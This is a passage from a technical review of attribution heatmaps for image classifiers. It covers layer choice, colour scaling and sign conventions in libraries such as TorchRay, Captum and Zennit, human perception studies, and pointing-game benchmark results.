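| Integrated gradients | ResNet152 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Input times gradient | VGG19 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Input times gradient | ResNet152 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

The rise from 0.30 to 0.78 means that the two methods now tend to succeed and fail on the same pictures. Their maps may still differ pixel by pixel, although the examples that Rao and colleagues show look alike.

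The grid score may overstate how useful this success is, because it doesn't penalize detail lost inside a 224-pixel cell. The widest filter spreads a single important pixel into a blob about 150 pixels across at half its peak value. A blob that size can show which of four pictures mattered, but not whether the network used the dog's ear or its collar. Blurring slightly lowered the scores in the disconnected grid, where spilling over a border is penalized.

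Blurring did not systematically improve input times gradient on ResNet18, ResNet152 or a version of VGG19 with batch normalisation. Batch normalisation centres each channel's values on zero, then rescales them and adds a learned constant. Rao and colleagues argue that this makes the signs of the next layer's inputs close to random and moves much of the evidence into the constants, which input times gradient leaves out. Comparing VGG19 with and without batch normalisation gives good evidence that batch normalisation is the cause, since the ResNets differ from VGG19 in many other ways. Blurring still improved integrated gradients on ResNet18, probably because that method's values add up to the full change in score from the baseline, including the effect of the constants.

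### Should each method be judged at its own layer?

Grad-CAM's inventors designed it for the last convolutional layer, so testing it at the pixels is arguably unfair. *NormGrad* (2019) applied it at five depths of VGG16 and got useful maps only at the deepest. Rebuffi and colleagues, two of whom developed TorchRay, explain that features become less specific to any class towards the input, and that the class information left in the gradient lies in how it varies from place to place, which Grad-CAM averages away. In Rao and colleagues' tests at the input, Grad-CAM's median grid score was below the 0.25 that an even map would get. This is a reason not to use Grad-CAM at the input, but it does not count against the method at the last convolutional layer, where people normally use it.

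The reply does not address the more important results. Integrated gradients and input times gradient matched Grad-CAM at Grad-CAM's own layer, and Grad-CAM highlighted the disconnected copy at that layer too. The comparison was not unfair to integrated gradients and input times gradient either, since their scores improved when they were moved away from the pixels, where people usually read them.

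The fair comparison depends on the claim. Someone choosing a tool to find the dog in a photograph should compare the methods with each at its usual layer. But if a paper claims that its new rule for combining gradients and activations is better than an old one, the comparison should use the same layer for both rules. Otherwise, the improvement may come from computing the map later in the network.

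The usual layer is not always the best one. Rebuffi and colleagues combined maps from all layers in a weighted average, and for several methods this located objects better than the best single layer. Early layers have finer grids and late layers separate the classes better, so their maps can complement each other. However, this result is only about locating objects, and a combined map is harder to interpret because its parts explain different stretches of the network.

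### Choosing a layer in a vision transformer

A vision transformer usually has no last convolutional layer, so Grad-CAM has to use another layer. ViT-B/16, a standard model, divides a 224 by 224 pixel image into a 14 by 14 grid of patches and passes a token for each patch through 12 blocks. In each block, the tokens exchange information through an attention step. A token in a late block may therefore carry information from anywhere in the image, so its position in the grid is an even weaker guide to which pixels mattered than a position in VGG16's last convolutional layer.

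*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists six places in each block from which software can take the activations. The software can compute the channel weights either by averaging the gradient over the patch tokens or by using the gradient at the class token. Over 12 blocks, these choices give 144 possible Grad-CAM maps for one picture and one class.

Wall and colleagues drew such maps for a photograph of a soft-coated wheaten terrier. Some were bright on the dog, some on its surroundings, and some looked almost like a negative. Middle blocks often gave more plausible maps than the last block. But if a researcher chooses a layer because its map covers the dog, that map can't serve as evidence that the network used the dog.

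In many papers, readers cannot tell which layer the map came from. Wall and colleagues examined 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers. Only 26 justified their adaptation or explicitly relied on earlier work that had adapted the method. Another 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, and 17 cited only a software library, pytorch-grad-cam.

The usual method in that library takes the activations from the normalisation step at the start of the last block, just before attention. At that point, the patch tokens can still affect the class token. Nishankar and colleagues use this method for ViT-B/16, without searching for a better layer.

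*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) also describes its choice as common practice, but it names a layer called "layernorm_after". In Hugging Face's widely used code for vision transformers, the layer with that name comes after the attention step. By then the patch tokens can no longer affect a score computed from the class token alone, so averaging the gradient over them would give a blank map. Weights from the class token would produce a visible map, but the highlighted patches' activations at that layer could not change the score, just as the disconnected second copy in Rao and colleagues' grid cannot.

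## How sign, scaling and colour change what the eye compares

Two maps read at the same layer can still look very different because of how plotting software turns their values into shades. Most of this software scales each map separately, so a white patch marks the highest value in that map alone. White patches in different heatmaps may therefore represent values that aren't comparable.

### How TorchRay turns a map into greys

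The example plotter in Facebook Research's TorchRay puts the photograph on the left and the map on the right. The map has a title above it giving the method and the class, but no scale bar. The plotter draws with a function called imsc, which works in four steps, according to Facebook's *Source code for torchray.utils*.

1. Use the lower and upper limits that the caller has supplied. If there are none, use the map's own smallest and largest values.
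2. Subtract the lower limit from every value, and divide by the distance between the limits.
3. Raise anything below 0 to 0, and lower anything above 1 to 1.
4. Copy the result into the red, green and blue channels, so that 0 is black, 1 is white and everything in between is grey.

The example plotter never supplies limits, so it scales every map by its own smallest and largest values, including when a user gives it the bulldog and cat maps together. The strongest pixel in each map is therefore white, even if one is a hundred times as strong as the other.

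A flat map has a range of zero, so dividing by the range in the second step produces undefined values. This happens with gradient maps at the last convolutional layer of ResNet152.

To put several maps on one scale, the user can call imsc directly and supply the limits. By default, imsc blends neighbouring values, so the visible squares of a coarse Grad-CAM map disappear. The example plotter switches this blending off for maps.

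Another TorchRay function draws a grid of maps. It also accepts shared limits, but then rescales the finished grid by the grid's own smallest and largest values. With limits of 0 and 20, a value of 10 should be mid-grey, but if 10 is the highest value in the grid, the second scaling turns it white. Maps within one grid remain comparable, but maps in separate grids may not be, even with the same limits.

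### Five pixels under min-max scaling

The table shows what the default scaling does, using invented numbers for five pixels from a picture of a dog and a cat. The row of signed contributions represents a method such as linear approximation, where a negative value is evidence against the class. Each cell gives the method's value, then the shade TorchRay draws, from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| Map | Dog's nose | Dog's ear | Cat's face | Grass | Wall |
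|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, "bulldog" | 0.02 → 0.1 | 0.01 → 0.05 | 0.01 → 0.05 | 0 → 0 | 0.20 → 1 |
| RISE, "bulldog" | 0.36 → 1 | 0.33 → 0.5 | 0.30 → 0 | 0.30 → 0 | 0.31 → 0.17 |
| Signed contributions, "bulldog" | 4 → 1 | 2 → 0.75 | −4 → 0 | 0 → 0.5 | 0 → 0.5 |
| Binary mask, "bulldog" | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| RISE, "tench" | 0.0012 → 0.67 | 0.0010 → 0 | 0.0011 → 0.33 | 0.0013 → 1 | 0.0011 → 0.33 |

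In the gradient map, one extreme pixel on the wall darkens everything else. The nose has twice the value of the ear, but both are nearly black. Without that pixel, the nose would be white and the ear mid-grey. Real gradient maps have this problem. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) reports that a few pixels typically have much higher gradients than the average, and that a map can come out almost entirely black unless the software caps those values.

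Scaling the RISE map for "bulldog" subtracts its lowest value, so the nose appears white and the grass black, although the nose's value is only 1.2 times that of the grass. This makes the pattern visible but hides how slight it is. With 1,000 masks, the difference of 0.01 between the wall and the grass is about the size of the sampling error, yet it takes up a sixth of the grey scale.

The signed map shows zero as grey. The grass and the wall have no effect on the score, but they look brighter than the cat's face, which has a large negative effect. Black means "no effect" in the gradient map and "strongest evidence against the dog" in the signed map. The shade of grey that represents zero also varies from picture to picture. If the cat's face had a value of −1 instead of −4, the grass would drop from 0.5 to 0.2, even though its effect on the score would still be zero.

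Scaling doesn't change the binary mask. Every pixel in its region is already full white, so the mask has stronger contrast than the graded maps beside it, whether or not the evidence is stronger.

The last row is the RISE map for a tench, a fish that is not in the picture. Its values differ only by noise, over a range of 0.0003 compared with 0.06 for the bulldog. Scaling stretches that noise from black to white, which makes it look as if the network detected a tench in the grass.

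### Three colour channels, one number

TorchRay reduces a pixel's three colour values to one by keeping the largest absolute value. Captum instead adds the three values with their signs, according to Meta's *Source code for captum.attr._utils.visualization*. An example in *Visualizing Results*, from the documentation of Zennit, another PyTorch attribution library, adds up the absolute values.

| Values for red, green and blue | TorchRay | Captum | Zennit's example |
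|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −3, 0.5) | 3 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 3 | 3 |

TorchRay gives the first pixel three times the value of the second, while Captum gives the second six times the value of the first. Rescaling the map later cannot undo this, because rescaling never changes which pixel has the higher value.

Summing a pixel's gradient over the three colour channels gives the rate at which the class score would rise if all three colour values rose together, which roughly means brightening the pixel. Brightening the first pixel would change the score little, but making it redder and less green would raise it a lot, and only the absolute values show this.

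Summing a pixel's colour values makes more sense when they are contributions to the score. If the red value adds 3 and the green value subtracts 3, they cancel, and the pixel contributes only the 0.5 from blue. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) uses the signed sum for integrated gradients, whose values are such contributions. A figure that places a gradient map from TorchRay beside an integrated-gradients map from Captum therefore compares two ways of combining colours as well as two methods.

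### Evidence for and against the class

Captum offers four ways to treat the sign of the combined value. Applied to the signed contributions in the table, (4, 2, −4, 0, 0), they give:

- absolute value, the default: (1, 0.5, 1, 0, 0)
- positive values only: (1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0)
- negative values only: (0, 0, 1, 0, 0)
- all values: (1, 0.5, −1, 0, 0).

The default display makes the cat's face look as important to "bulldog" as the dog's nose, without showing that the face counts against that class. Showing only positive values makes the face look as irrelevant as the grass.

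Smilkov and colleagues argue for absolute values because the sign of a gradient depends on the colours in the scene. A white ball on a dark background tends to have a positive gradient, because brightening the ball would make it stand out more, while a dark ball on a bright background tends to have a negative one. Both balls matter equally to the class "ball". The researchers found that absolute values gave clearer maps on ImageNet pictures. They consider the sign useful for handwritten digits, because the digits in their data are always white and so a positive gradient indicates evidence for the class.

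The argument applies to gradients but not to contributions. Dark pixels have negative values after colour standardisation, so multiplying the dark ball's negative gradient by them gives a positive contribution, the same sign as for the white ball. Once a method multiplies by the input, the sign shows whether a pixel raised or lowered the score relative to a reference of zero, and taking the absolute value discards that information. But as Smilkov and colleagues point out, the multiplication also prevents a pixel with a value of exactly zero from ever appearing in the map, so a black ball is invisible if zero stands for black.

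Researchers still use several conventions. In their 2026 benchmark, Nishankar and colleagues take the absolute value of every map and then apply min-max scaling, because some methods produce signed values and others do not. They do this before computing their scores, so it affects the scores as well as the pictures. Because taking the absolute value removes the sign, a method that correctly marks the cat as evidence against "bulldog" would appear to highlight the wrong animal.

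*Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) instead sets negative values to zero and scales the rest to sum to one, which would turn the signed row into (0.67, 0.33, 0, 0, 0). It reports that this worked better than several alternatives that kept the negative values. But it was testing how well the values predict which objects people look at, so the result is not evidence that the negative values misrepresent the model.

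Better evidence about signs comes from a network whose workings are known. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a network with weights set by hand so that it counts pixels of certain colours and picks the most common colour. Pixels of the chosen colour raise its probability, and pixels of competing colours lower it. DeepSHAP, a method that divides the change in output relative to a reference among the pixels, found the right pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. For DeepSHAP on this network, a heatmap of absolute values would be more accurate than a signed one, though the same need not hold for other methods.

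Grad-CAM and extremal perturbation maps have no negative values. In a row of heatmaps where blue means evidence against the class, those two maps therefore contain no blue regardless of how the network behaves.

### Keeping zero in the middle

A signed colour scale, such as blue through white to red, works only if zero is white. Zennit's symmetric setting does this by setting the limits to plus and minus the largest absolute value in the map. For the values (4, 2, −1, 0, 0), the limits are −4 and 4, so zero maps to 0.5, which is white, and −1 maps to 0.375, a pale blue.

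Plain min-max scaling would use −1 and 4 as its limits and put zero at 0.2, which is a fairly strong blue. The grass and the wall would then look like evidence against the dog. Zennit's documentation shows the same effect with a test image and warns that the map appears mostly negative. But blue–white–red and min-max scaling are both Zennit's defaults, so a user who changes neither setting gets the combination the documentation advises against.

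Scaling can give a map signs it did not have. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) repeated an earlier study of maps that contrast a class with its competitors. With FullGrad, a gradient method that also counts the contributions of the network's constant terms, the maps were negative everywhere. They resembled the contrastive maps from other methods only after normalisation. The review also found differences from the original study's pictures. It attributes these to plotting, but could not confirm this because the original paper did not describe its plotting in detail.

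Symmetric scaling keeps zero, the signs and the ratios between values, but it loses their overall size, and one extreme pixel can wash out the rest of the map. It also leaves half of the colour scale unused on a map without negative values. For such maps, Zennit recommends fixing the lower limit at zero and taking the upper limit from the map. With these limits, the bulldog's RISE map becomes (1, 0.92, 0.83, 0.83, 0.86). This shows more accurately how little the values differ, but it makes the dog much harder to see.

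### Dealing with extreme pixels

Captum also divides without subtracting the minimum, but it caps the highest values first. It sorts the absolute values from low to high and adds them up until the sum reaches 98 per cent of the total. The last value added becomes the upper limit, and Captum draws everything above it at full strength.

This cap has no effect when the highest pixel holds more than 2 per cent of the total, because the running total doesn't reach 98 per cent until it includes that pixel. In the gradient row, the wall accounts for 0.20 of the total of 0.24, or 83 per cent, so the limit is 0.20 and nothing changes.

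Making a single outlier 10 per cent larger can turn a uniformly strong map almost blank. For example, a map might have 50,176 pixels, all with the value 1 except for one outlier. If the outlier is 1,000, it holds 1.95 per cent of the total, so the limit is 1 and the whole map is at full strength. If the outlier is 1,100, it holds 2.15 per cent, so the limit is 1,100 and every other pixel falls below 0.001.

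Smilkov and colleagues instead cap values at the 99th percentile, so the top 1 per cent of pixels, about 500 in a 224 by 224 picture, all appear equally bright. This works however extreme those pixels are, and Kavak and Wachinger use a similar cap at the 99.5th percentile. But the cap hides any difference among the strongest pixels. A bird 16 pixels across covers at most about 250 pixels, so if the map marks it correctly, the whole bird can become a uniform patch, with the head looking no more important than the tail.

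Two other options are more drastic because they ignore the size of the values. One replaces each value with its rank. The other uses a single colour to mark the same share of pixels in every map, such as the top 10 per cent. The next table applies these rules to the gradient and RISE rows for "bulldog". Five pixels are too few for a 99th percentile, so the third rule caps each map at its second-highest value.

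| Rule | Gradient | RISE |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max scaling | (0.1, 0.05, 0.05, 0, 1) | (1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0.17) |
| Captum's cap | (0.1, 0.05, 0.05, 0, 1) | (1, 0.92, 0.83, 0.83, 0.86) |
| Cap at the second-highest value | (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 0.91, 0.91, 0.94) |
| Rank, from 0 to 1 | (0.75, 0.38, 0.38, 0, 1) | (1, 0.75, 0.13, 0.13, 0.5) |
| Top two of five pixels | (1, 0, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) |

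Ranks show whether two methods put the pixels in the same order, regardless of their units, but they exaggerate small differences. The wall gets 0.5 in the RISE row, although it barely differs from the grass. Ranking a map of pure noise, like the one for "tench", would also spread its pixels evenly from black to white.

Showing the same number of top-ranked pixels from every map suits a comparison with extremal perturbation, whose masks already have a fixed area. No map can then look better just by being brighter or covering more. But the reader can't see how pixels rank inside the region or how narrowly others missed it, and the result depends on the area chosen. It can also depend on how the software sorts tied pixels. If the chosen area is 10 per cent of the picture and Grad-CAM gives positive values to only 6 per cent, the other 4 per cent have to come from pixels that are all exactly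 zero.

### When maps can share a scale

Shared limits make sense when the numbers have the same meaning in every map, as they do in two RISE maps from the same network with the same settings. If the maps for "bulldog" and "tench" both use limits of 0 and 0.36, the tench map is black everywhere, as it should be, but the bulldog map is a nearly uniform light grey because of its high floor. To bring out the pattern, the user can subtract each map's average score over all masks, much as the debiasing correction does, and apply shared limits to the result. With a floor of 0.30 and limits of 0 and 0.06, the bulldog map looks just as it did under min-max scaling, while the tench map stays black.

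*Expresso-AI* (2026), which explains a model for diagnosing depression from video, scales the attribution values of a whole clip together. If each frame had its own scale, a frame with little effect on the diagnosis would look as bright as one that determined it.

Comparing two classes on separate scales can still be useful, but it shows only differences in the layout of their maps, not in their strength. Smilkov and colleagues scaled each class's map to the range from 0 to 1, subtracted one from the other and drew the difference in red and blue. Suppose the dog's map has values of 8 and 2 at two places, and the cat's map has 0.4 and 0.1. Scaling turns both pairs into 1 and 0, so the difference is zero at both places, although the dog's original values are twenty times as large.

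De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, measured how much separate scaling distorts maps when the feature of interest is absent. Their maps show where a network recognises a concept, such as stripes, that the user defines with example pictures. They set two limits for each concept in advance and use them to scale every new map. For each example picture, they compute a mean that gives more weight to high values. The upper limit is the median of these means over pictures that contain the concept, and the lower limit is the median over pictures that do not.

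To test this, they trained a small network on pictures of cucumbers, taxis and zebras, each with a coloured square containing a letter. The network learned to recognise the squares with the letters C and T. For each letter, they made maps for 200 pictures with the square and 200 without it, at three layers, and averaged the results:

| Letter and scaling | Error when the square is present | Average brightness when it is absent |
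|---|---|---|
| C, limits from examples | 0.045 | 0.003 |
| C, min-max for each map | 0.042 | 0.441 |
| T, limits from examples | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| T, min-max for each map | 0.045 | 0.267 |

The two kinds of scaling did about equally well when the square was present. When it was absent, the maps with fixed limits were almost black, but the separately scaled maps had bright areas that could be mistaken for a detection. A researcher who looked only at pictures containing the object would miss this problem, and most published heatmaps are of such pictures.

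This is strong evidence on that point because the correct map for a missing square is blank. The effect sizes apply only to one small network and to concept maps, which do not explain a class score. Limits set from examples must also be based on a suitable summary of them. When De Santis and colleagues used the ordinary mean instead, the brightness without the square rose to 0.034 for C and 0.017 for T, and the error with the square roughly doubled.

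Captum prints a warning that the picture may be misleading if the upper limit is below 0.00001, which gives some protection against blank maps that look full. But this threshold is the same whatever units a method uses, so the RISE map for "tench", with values around 0.001, would not trigger a warning.

Sharing colour limits across methods usually makes no sense. If the gradient and RISE rows both used limits of 0 and 0.36, the dog's nose would be at 0.06 on the colour scale in the gradient map, and the grass would be at 0.83 in the RISE map. This would not show that the grass matters more in RISE than the nose does in the gradient method, because the two methods use different units. Recording pixels from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 would divide every gradient by 255 but leave the RISE values unchanged.

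Methods that measure contributions to the same class score are a partial exception. For instance, linear approximation and Grad-CAM can share a colour scale when applied at the same layer. If the layers have different grid sizes, the values aren't directly comparable. A contribution of 10 averages 0.05 per cell over the 196 cells of a 14 by 14 grid, but only 0.0002 per pixel over 50,176 pixels. The user would have to sum the pixel values within each cell before putting both maps on the same scale.

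A colour bar doesn't always solve these problems. Captum leaves the bar out by default. If the user switches it on, Captum draws it from the scaled values, so it runs from 0 to 1, or from −1 to 1 for signed maps. The bars for "bulldog" and "tench" would have the same labels. To show that one map is hundreds of times weaker, a figure has to print the limits in the original units.

### How people read the displays

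Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, discuss the visual comparison of maps that predict where people look in a picture. They note that viewers respond mainly to the highest values and hardly perceive small ones, and that contrast strongly affects how good a map seems. This matters for attribution maps because min-max scaling gives each one a white peak, and the width of the peak and the darkness around it depend on the outliers and the floor.

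Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, tested how people judge the same map in different displays. They made Grad-CAM maps for ImageNet pictures and recruited 90 people, 49 from an online platform and 41 college students. Thirty people saw heatmaps, thirty saw contour lines, and thirty saw binary masks that showed only the area above a threshold. In each of 60 trials, participants saw nine versions of one map with different limits or thresholds, and picked every version they thought captured the outlined object faithfully.

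The display made little difference when the map fitted the object badly. As the fit improved, acceptance rose more for heatmaps and contours than for masks. The study measured fit as the area shared by map and object divided by the area covered by either. For every increase of 0.1 in this measure, participants accepted about 0.85 more versions with contours, 0.80 more with heatmaps and 0.44 more with masks. For one polar bear picture, a participant accepted six of the nine heatmaps, while another accepted three of the nine masks. The first apparently ignored the dim areas around the bear, but a mask shows all included areas at the same strength.

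This suggests that a near-binary mask from extremal perturbation is at a disadvantage compared with a Grad-CAM heatmap that fits the object equally well. The study doesn't show this directly, since all its maps came from Grad-CAM and each person saw only one kind of display.

People were also more tolerant of maps that covered too much than of maps that covered too little. On average, they accepted 3.6 of the nine versions when the map extended beyond the object and 2.4 when it missed parts of the object. The preference was strongest for contours and heatmaps. When the map extended beyond the object, people accepted 4.2 versions as contours and 3.9 as heatmaps, compared with 2.6 as masks. This may favour broad, smooth maps when they appear next to maps that mark only a small part of the object, such as a dog's nose.

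For heatmaps, the lower limit influenced people's judgement more than the upper one. Raising it turns weak areas black, so a map that extends beyond the object appears to fit it better. Someone preparing a figure could therefore make a method look more accurate without changing the map's values. Zhao and colleagues also found that people responded similarly to the usual full range from 0 to 1 and to narrower ranges with about the same midpoint, so changing the contrast alone had less effect than shifting the range.

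The participants judged only whether a map matched the object, which is also the impression that most readers take from a row of heatmaps.

### The choice of colours

TorchRay's grey scale gets steadily lighter as the values rise. Many papers instead use a rainbow from blue through green and yellow to red. *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that rainbow scales are controversial but keeps one because it is the norm for these maps. One objection is that a rainbow does not get steadily lighter. Yellow is lighter than both green and red, so viewers can see a bright ring around a peak where the values rise smoothly. The rainbow's lowest value is also a conspicuous blue, which tints the background when the map lies over a photograph.

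Direct evidence that colours affect understanding is mixed. In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) showed heatmaps to 455 people, 78 of whom reported a visual impairment, mostly colour blindness. Each participant saw 16 pictures with maps from one of three attribution methods and judged whether the model's prediction was correct. The maps appeared in three colour scales: blue–white–red, a softer blue-to-red scale called Coolwarm, and Cividis, a dark-blue-to-yellow scale designed for people with colour vision deficiencies.

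Participants were right 51.4 per cent of the time, about as often as by guessing, although their average confidence was 73 per cent. Labarta and colleagues report no significant difference in accuracy between the colour scales. This is weak evidence that colour doesn't matter, because the experiment can't show that one scale is better if people can't do the task with any of them. Their published tests also compare participants with and without impairments under each scale, rather than comparing the scales with each other.

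The colours did seem to affect how the task felt. Participants with impairments reported less confidence and more effort under all three scales. The gap between the two groups' efficiency ratings was 0.25 for blue–white–red, 0.52 for Cividis and 0.69 for Coolwarm, where 0 means no difference and 1 means that everyone without an impairment gave a better rating than everyone with one. Cividis, which was designed for accessibility, therefore did worse than ordinary blue–white–red. One possible reason is that Cividis has no neutral colour in the middle, which makes signed maps harder to read, but the study did not test this.

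The experiment did not include Captum's default scale for showing positive and negative values together, which runs from red through white to green. People with the most common kinds of colour blindness struggle to tell red from green, so they may mistake evidence against a class for evidence for it.

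## Scoring maps by where the object is

Localisation scores measure how well an attribution map matches the position of an object. They need pictures in which people have marked the objects with boxes or exact outlines.

### The pointing game and the energy fraction

Zhang and colleagues introduced the pointing game together with excitation backpropagation. The researcher makes a map for a class that is present in the picture and finds the map's highest point. The point is a hit if it falls on an object of that class and a miss otherwise. Accuracy is the share of hits for each class, averaged over the classes, so a class with 100 pictures counts as much as one with 2,000.

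Zhang and colleagues considered this a fair test of different kinds of map because it needs little processing and does not require a map to cover the whole object. They also allowed a margin of 15 pixels around each object to avoid penalising methods with very coarse maps. The *pointing game* code in Facebook's TorchRay draws a circle of that radius around the map's highest point and counts a hit if the circle touches the object. For an object 50 pixels square, the margin makes the target's area about two and a half times as large.

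The energy fraction is the sum of the map's values inside the object's box divided by the sum over the whole map. *Score-CAM* (2019) introduced it as the "energy-based pointing game". If the values inside the box add up to 6 and those outside add up to 4, the energy fraction is 0.6. A flat map scores the share of the picture that the box covers. *Score-CAM* left out pictures in which the object filled more than half the frame, and notes that exact outlines would be more accurate than boxes.

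### TorchRay's results from 2019

Facebook Research published pointing-game results for two photo datasets, PASCAL VOC 2007 (20 classes, marked with boxes) and COCO (80 classes, marked with outlines). A picture counts as "difficult" if the chosen class covers less than a quarter of the area and at least one other class is present. Each cell below gives the accuracy in per cent with VGG16, then with ResNet50.

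| Method | VOC, all | VOC, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.6 / 69.6 | 42.4 / 42.4 | 27.8 / 27.8 | 19.5 / 19.5 |
| Gradient | 76.3 / 72.3 | 56.9 / 56.8 | 37.7 / 35.0 | 31.4 / 29.4 |
| DeConvNet | 67.5 / 68.6 | 44.2 / 44.7 | 30.7 / 30.0 | 23.0 / 21.9 |
| Guided backpropagation | 75.9 / 77.2 | 53.0 / 59.4 | 39.1 / 42.1 | 31.4 / 35.3 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 77.1 / 84.5 | 56.6 / 70.8 | 39.8 / 49.6 | 32.8 / 43.9 |
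| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 79.9 / 90.7 | 66.5 / 82.1 | 49.7 / 58.5 | 44.3 / 53.6 |
| RISE (mean of 3 runs) | 86.9 / 86.4 | 75.1 / 78.8 | 50.8 / 54.7 | 45.3 / 50.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 / 90.4 | 74.0 / 82.3 | 54.2 / 57.3 | 49.0 / 52.3 |
| Extremal perturbation (mean of 3 runs) | 88.0 / 88.9 | 76.1 / 78.7 | 51.5 / 56.5 | 45.9 / 51.5 |

Always pointing at the centre of the picture scores 69.6 per cent on VOC, because many of its objects are large and central. With VGG16, the gradient method scores only 6.7 points more than this baseline, and DeConvNet scores less. An accuracy of 76 per cent therefore means little unless it is compared with the centre baseline. The methods' scores differ more on the difficult pictures.

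No method leads on every combination of image collection and network. Extremal perturbation leads on VOC with VGG16, and Grad-CAM leads on COCO with VGG16. With ResNet50, contrastive excitation backpropagation leads on both collections, except that Grad-CAM is 0.2 points ahead on the difficult VOC pictures. Extremal perturbation, the developers' own method, comes first in only one of the four combinations, so there is little sign that the shared code is biased towards it. The rankings also depend a good deal on the network. On VOC, for example, contrastive excitation backpropagation is fourth with VGG16 and first with ResNet50.

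The implementation also affects the scores. Zhang and colleagues used an improved version of DeConvNet, blurred its maps slightly, and reported 75.5 per cent on VOC with VGG16, eight points more than TorchRay. For the gradient method, the two results differ by only 0.3 points.

### How a mask gets a highest point

Extremal perturbation's near-binary masks have no single highest point, so Fong and colleagues computed masks for four areas, added them up and blurred the total. The areas were 2.5, 5, 10 and 20 per cent of the picture for VOC, and 1.8, 2.5, 5 and 10 per cent for COCO, where objects are smaller.

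If each mask lies inside the next larger one, the pixels of the smallest mask belong to all four and add up to 4. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, about 1,250 pixels then tie for first place. The blur breaks the tie by giving higher values to pixels surrounded by high values, usually near the middle of the region. Its standard deviation is 9 per cent of the picture's shorter side, here about 20 pixels.

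The blur can also move the peak off the region. Two small, equally strong fragments less than about 40 pixels apart merge into one peak midway between them, where the masks may have selected nothing. The score of 88.0 per cent therefore depends on this conversion as well as on the masks. The choice of areas also relied on knowing how large the objects in each collection are.

Researchers adjust other methods too. Zhang and colleagues chose a layer for each network using a separate set of pictures. The supplement to *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi and colleagues, 2020) lists the layer that gave each method its best VOC score. For Grad-CAM, it was at the end of the convolutional part in both networks. For guided backpropagation, it was the third of four stages in ResNet50 but the input picture in VGG16. A method's rank can therefore depend on whether researchers looked for its best layer.

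### Thirteen methods on eight networks

In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues published a comparison that includes much newer networks. They used 1,000 images from ImageNet-S, which adds exact outlines to ImageNet, and explained the class each network predicted. They scored each map's highest point against the smallest box around the outline, and its energy fraction against the outline.

VarGrad computes the gradient for many noisy copies of the picture and takes the variance at each pixel, whereas SmoothGrad takes the average. Grad-CAM++ uses higher-order derivatives to set the channel weights. GradientSHAP averages gradients between the picture and randomly chosen baselines. Attention rollout traces attention weights through a transformer, and AttnLRP extends LRP to attention. LIME hides patches of the picture and fits a linear model to the network's responses.

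The table covers ResNet-50, the vision transformer ViT-B/16 and six newer designs. Swin-B, PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S use restricted forms of attention, and MobileViT combines attention with convolution. The two EfficientViT networks use linear attention, which takes less computation and omits the usual softmax. In cells with two numbers, the first is the pointing score and the second is the energy fraction.

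| Method | ResNet-50 | MobileViT | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | PVT-v2 | MaxViT-S | EfficientViT-B1 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.82 / 0.44 | 0.90 / 0.46 | 0.65 / 0.30 | 0.62 / 0.29 | 0.62 / 0.32 | 0.58 / 0.28 | 0.86 / 0.43 | 0.66 / 0.38 |
| Input times gradient | 0.86 / 0.44 | 0.88 / 0.46 | 0.64 / 0.31 | 0.67 / 0.31 | 0.66 / 0.35 | 0.56 / 0.29 | 0.74 / 0.44 | 0.64 / 0.39 |
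| SmoothGrad | 0.97 / 0.46 | 0.92 / 0.44 | 0.85 / 0.40 | 0.79 / 0.37 | 0.92 / 0.43 | 0.70 / 0.38 | 0.92 / 0.43 | 0.92 / 0.45 |
| VarGrad | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.90 / 0.55 | 0.76 / 0.40 | 0.71 / 0.39 | 0.88 / 0.53 | 0.68 / 0.44 | 0.90 / 0.54 | 0.92 / 0.57 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 / 0.58 | 1.00 / 0.55 | 0.93 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 0.51 | 0.84 / 0.43 | 1.00 / 0.60 | 0.70 / 0.39 | 0.55 / 0.27 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 / 0.51 | 1.00 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.44 | 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.88 / 0.42 | 0.80 / 0.43 | 0.44 / 0.28 | 0.56 / 0.30 |
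| Integrated gradients | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Occlusion | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| RISE | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| LIME | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Attention rollout | – | – | 0.64 | – | – | – | – | – |
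| AttnLRP | – | – | 0.83 | – | – | – | – | – |

A random point scores 0.61 in the pointing game, because the boxes cover 59 per cent of the picture on average. The outlines cover 18 per cent, so a random map has an energy fraction (the share of its total value that lies on the object) of 0.18. Grad-CAM has a perfect pointing score on three networks, but its energy fractions there are 0.51, 0.55 and 0.60. No method has an energy fraction above 0.60 on any network.

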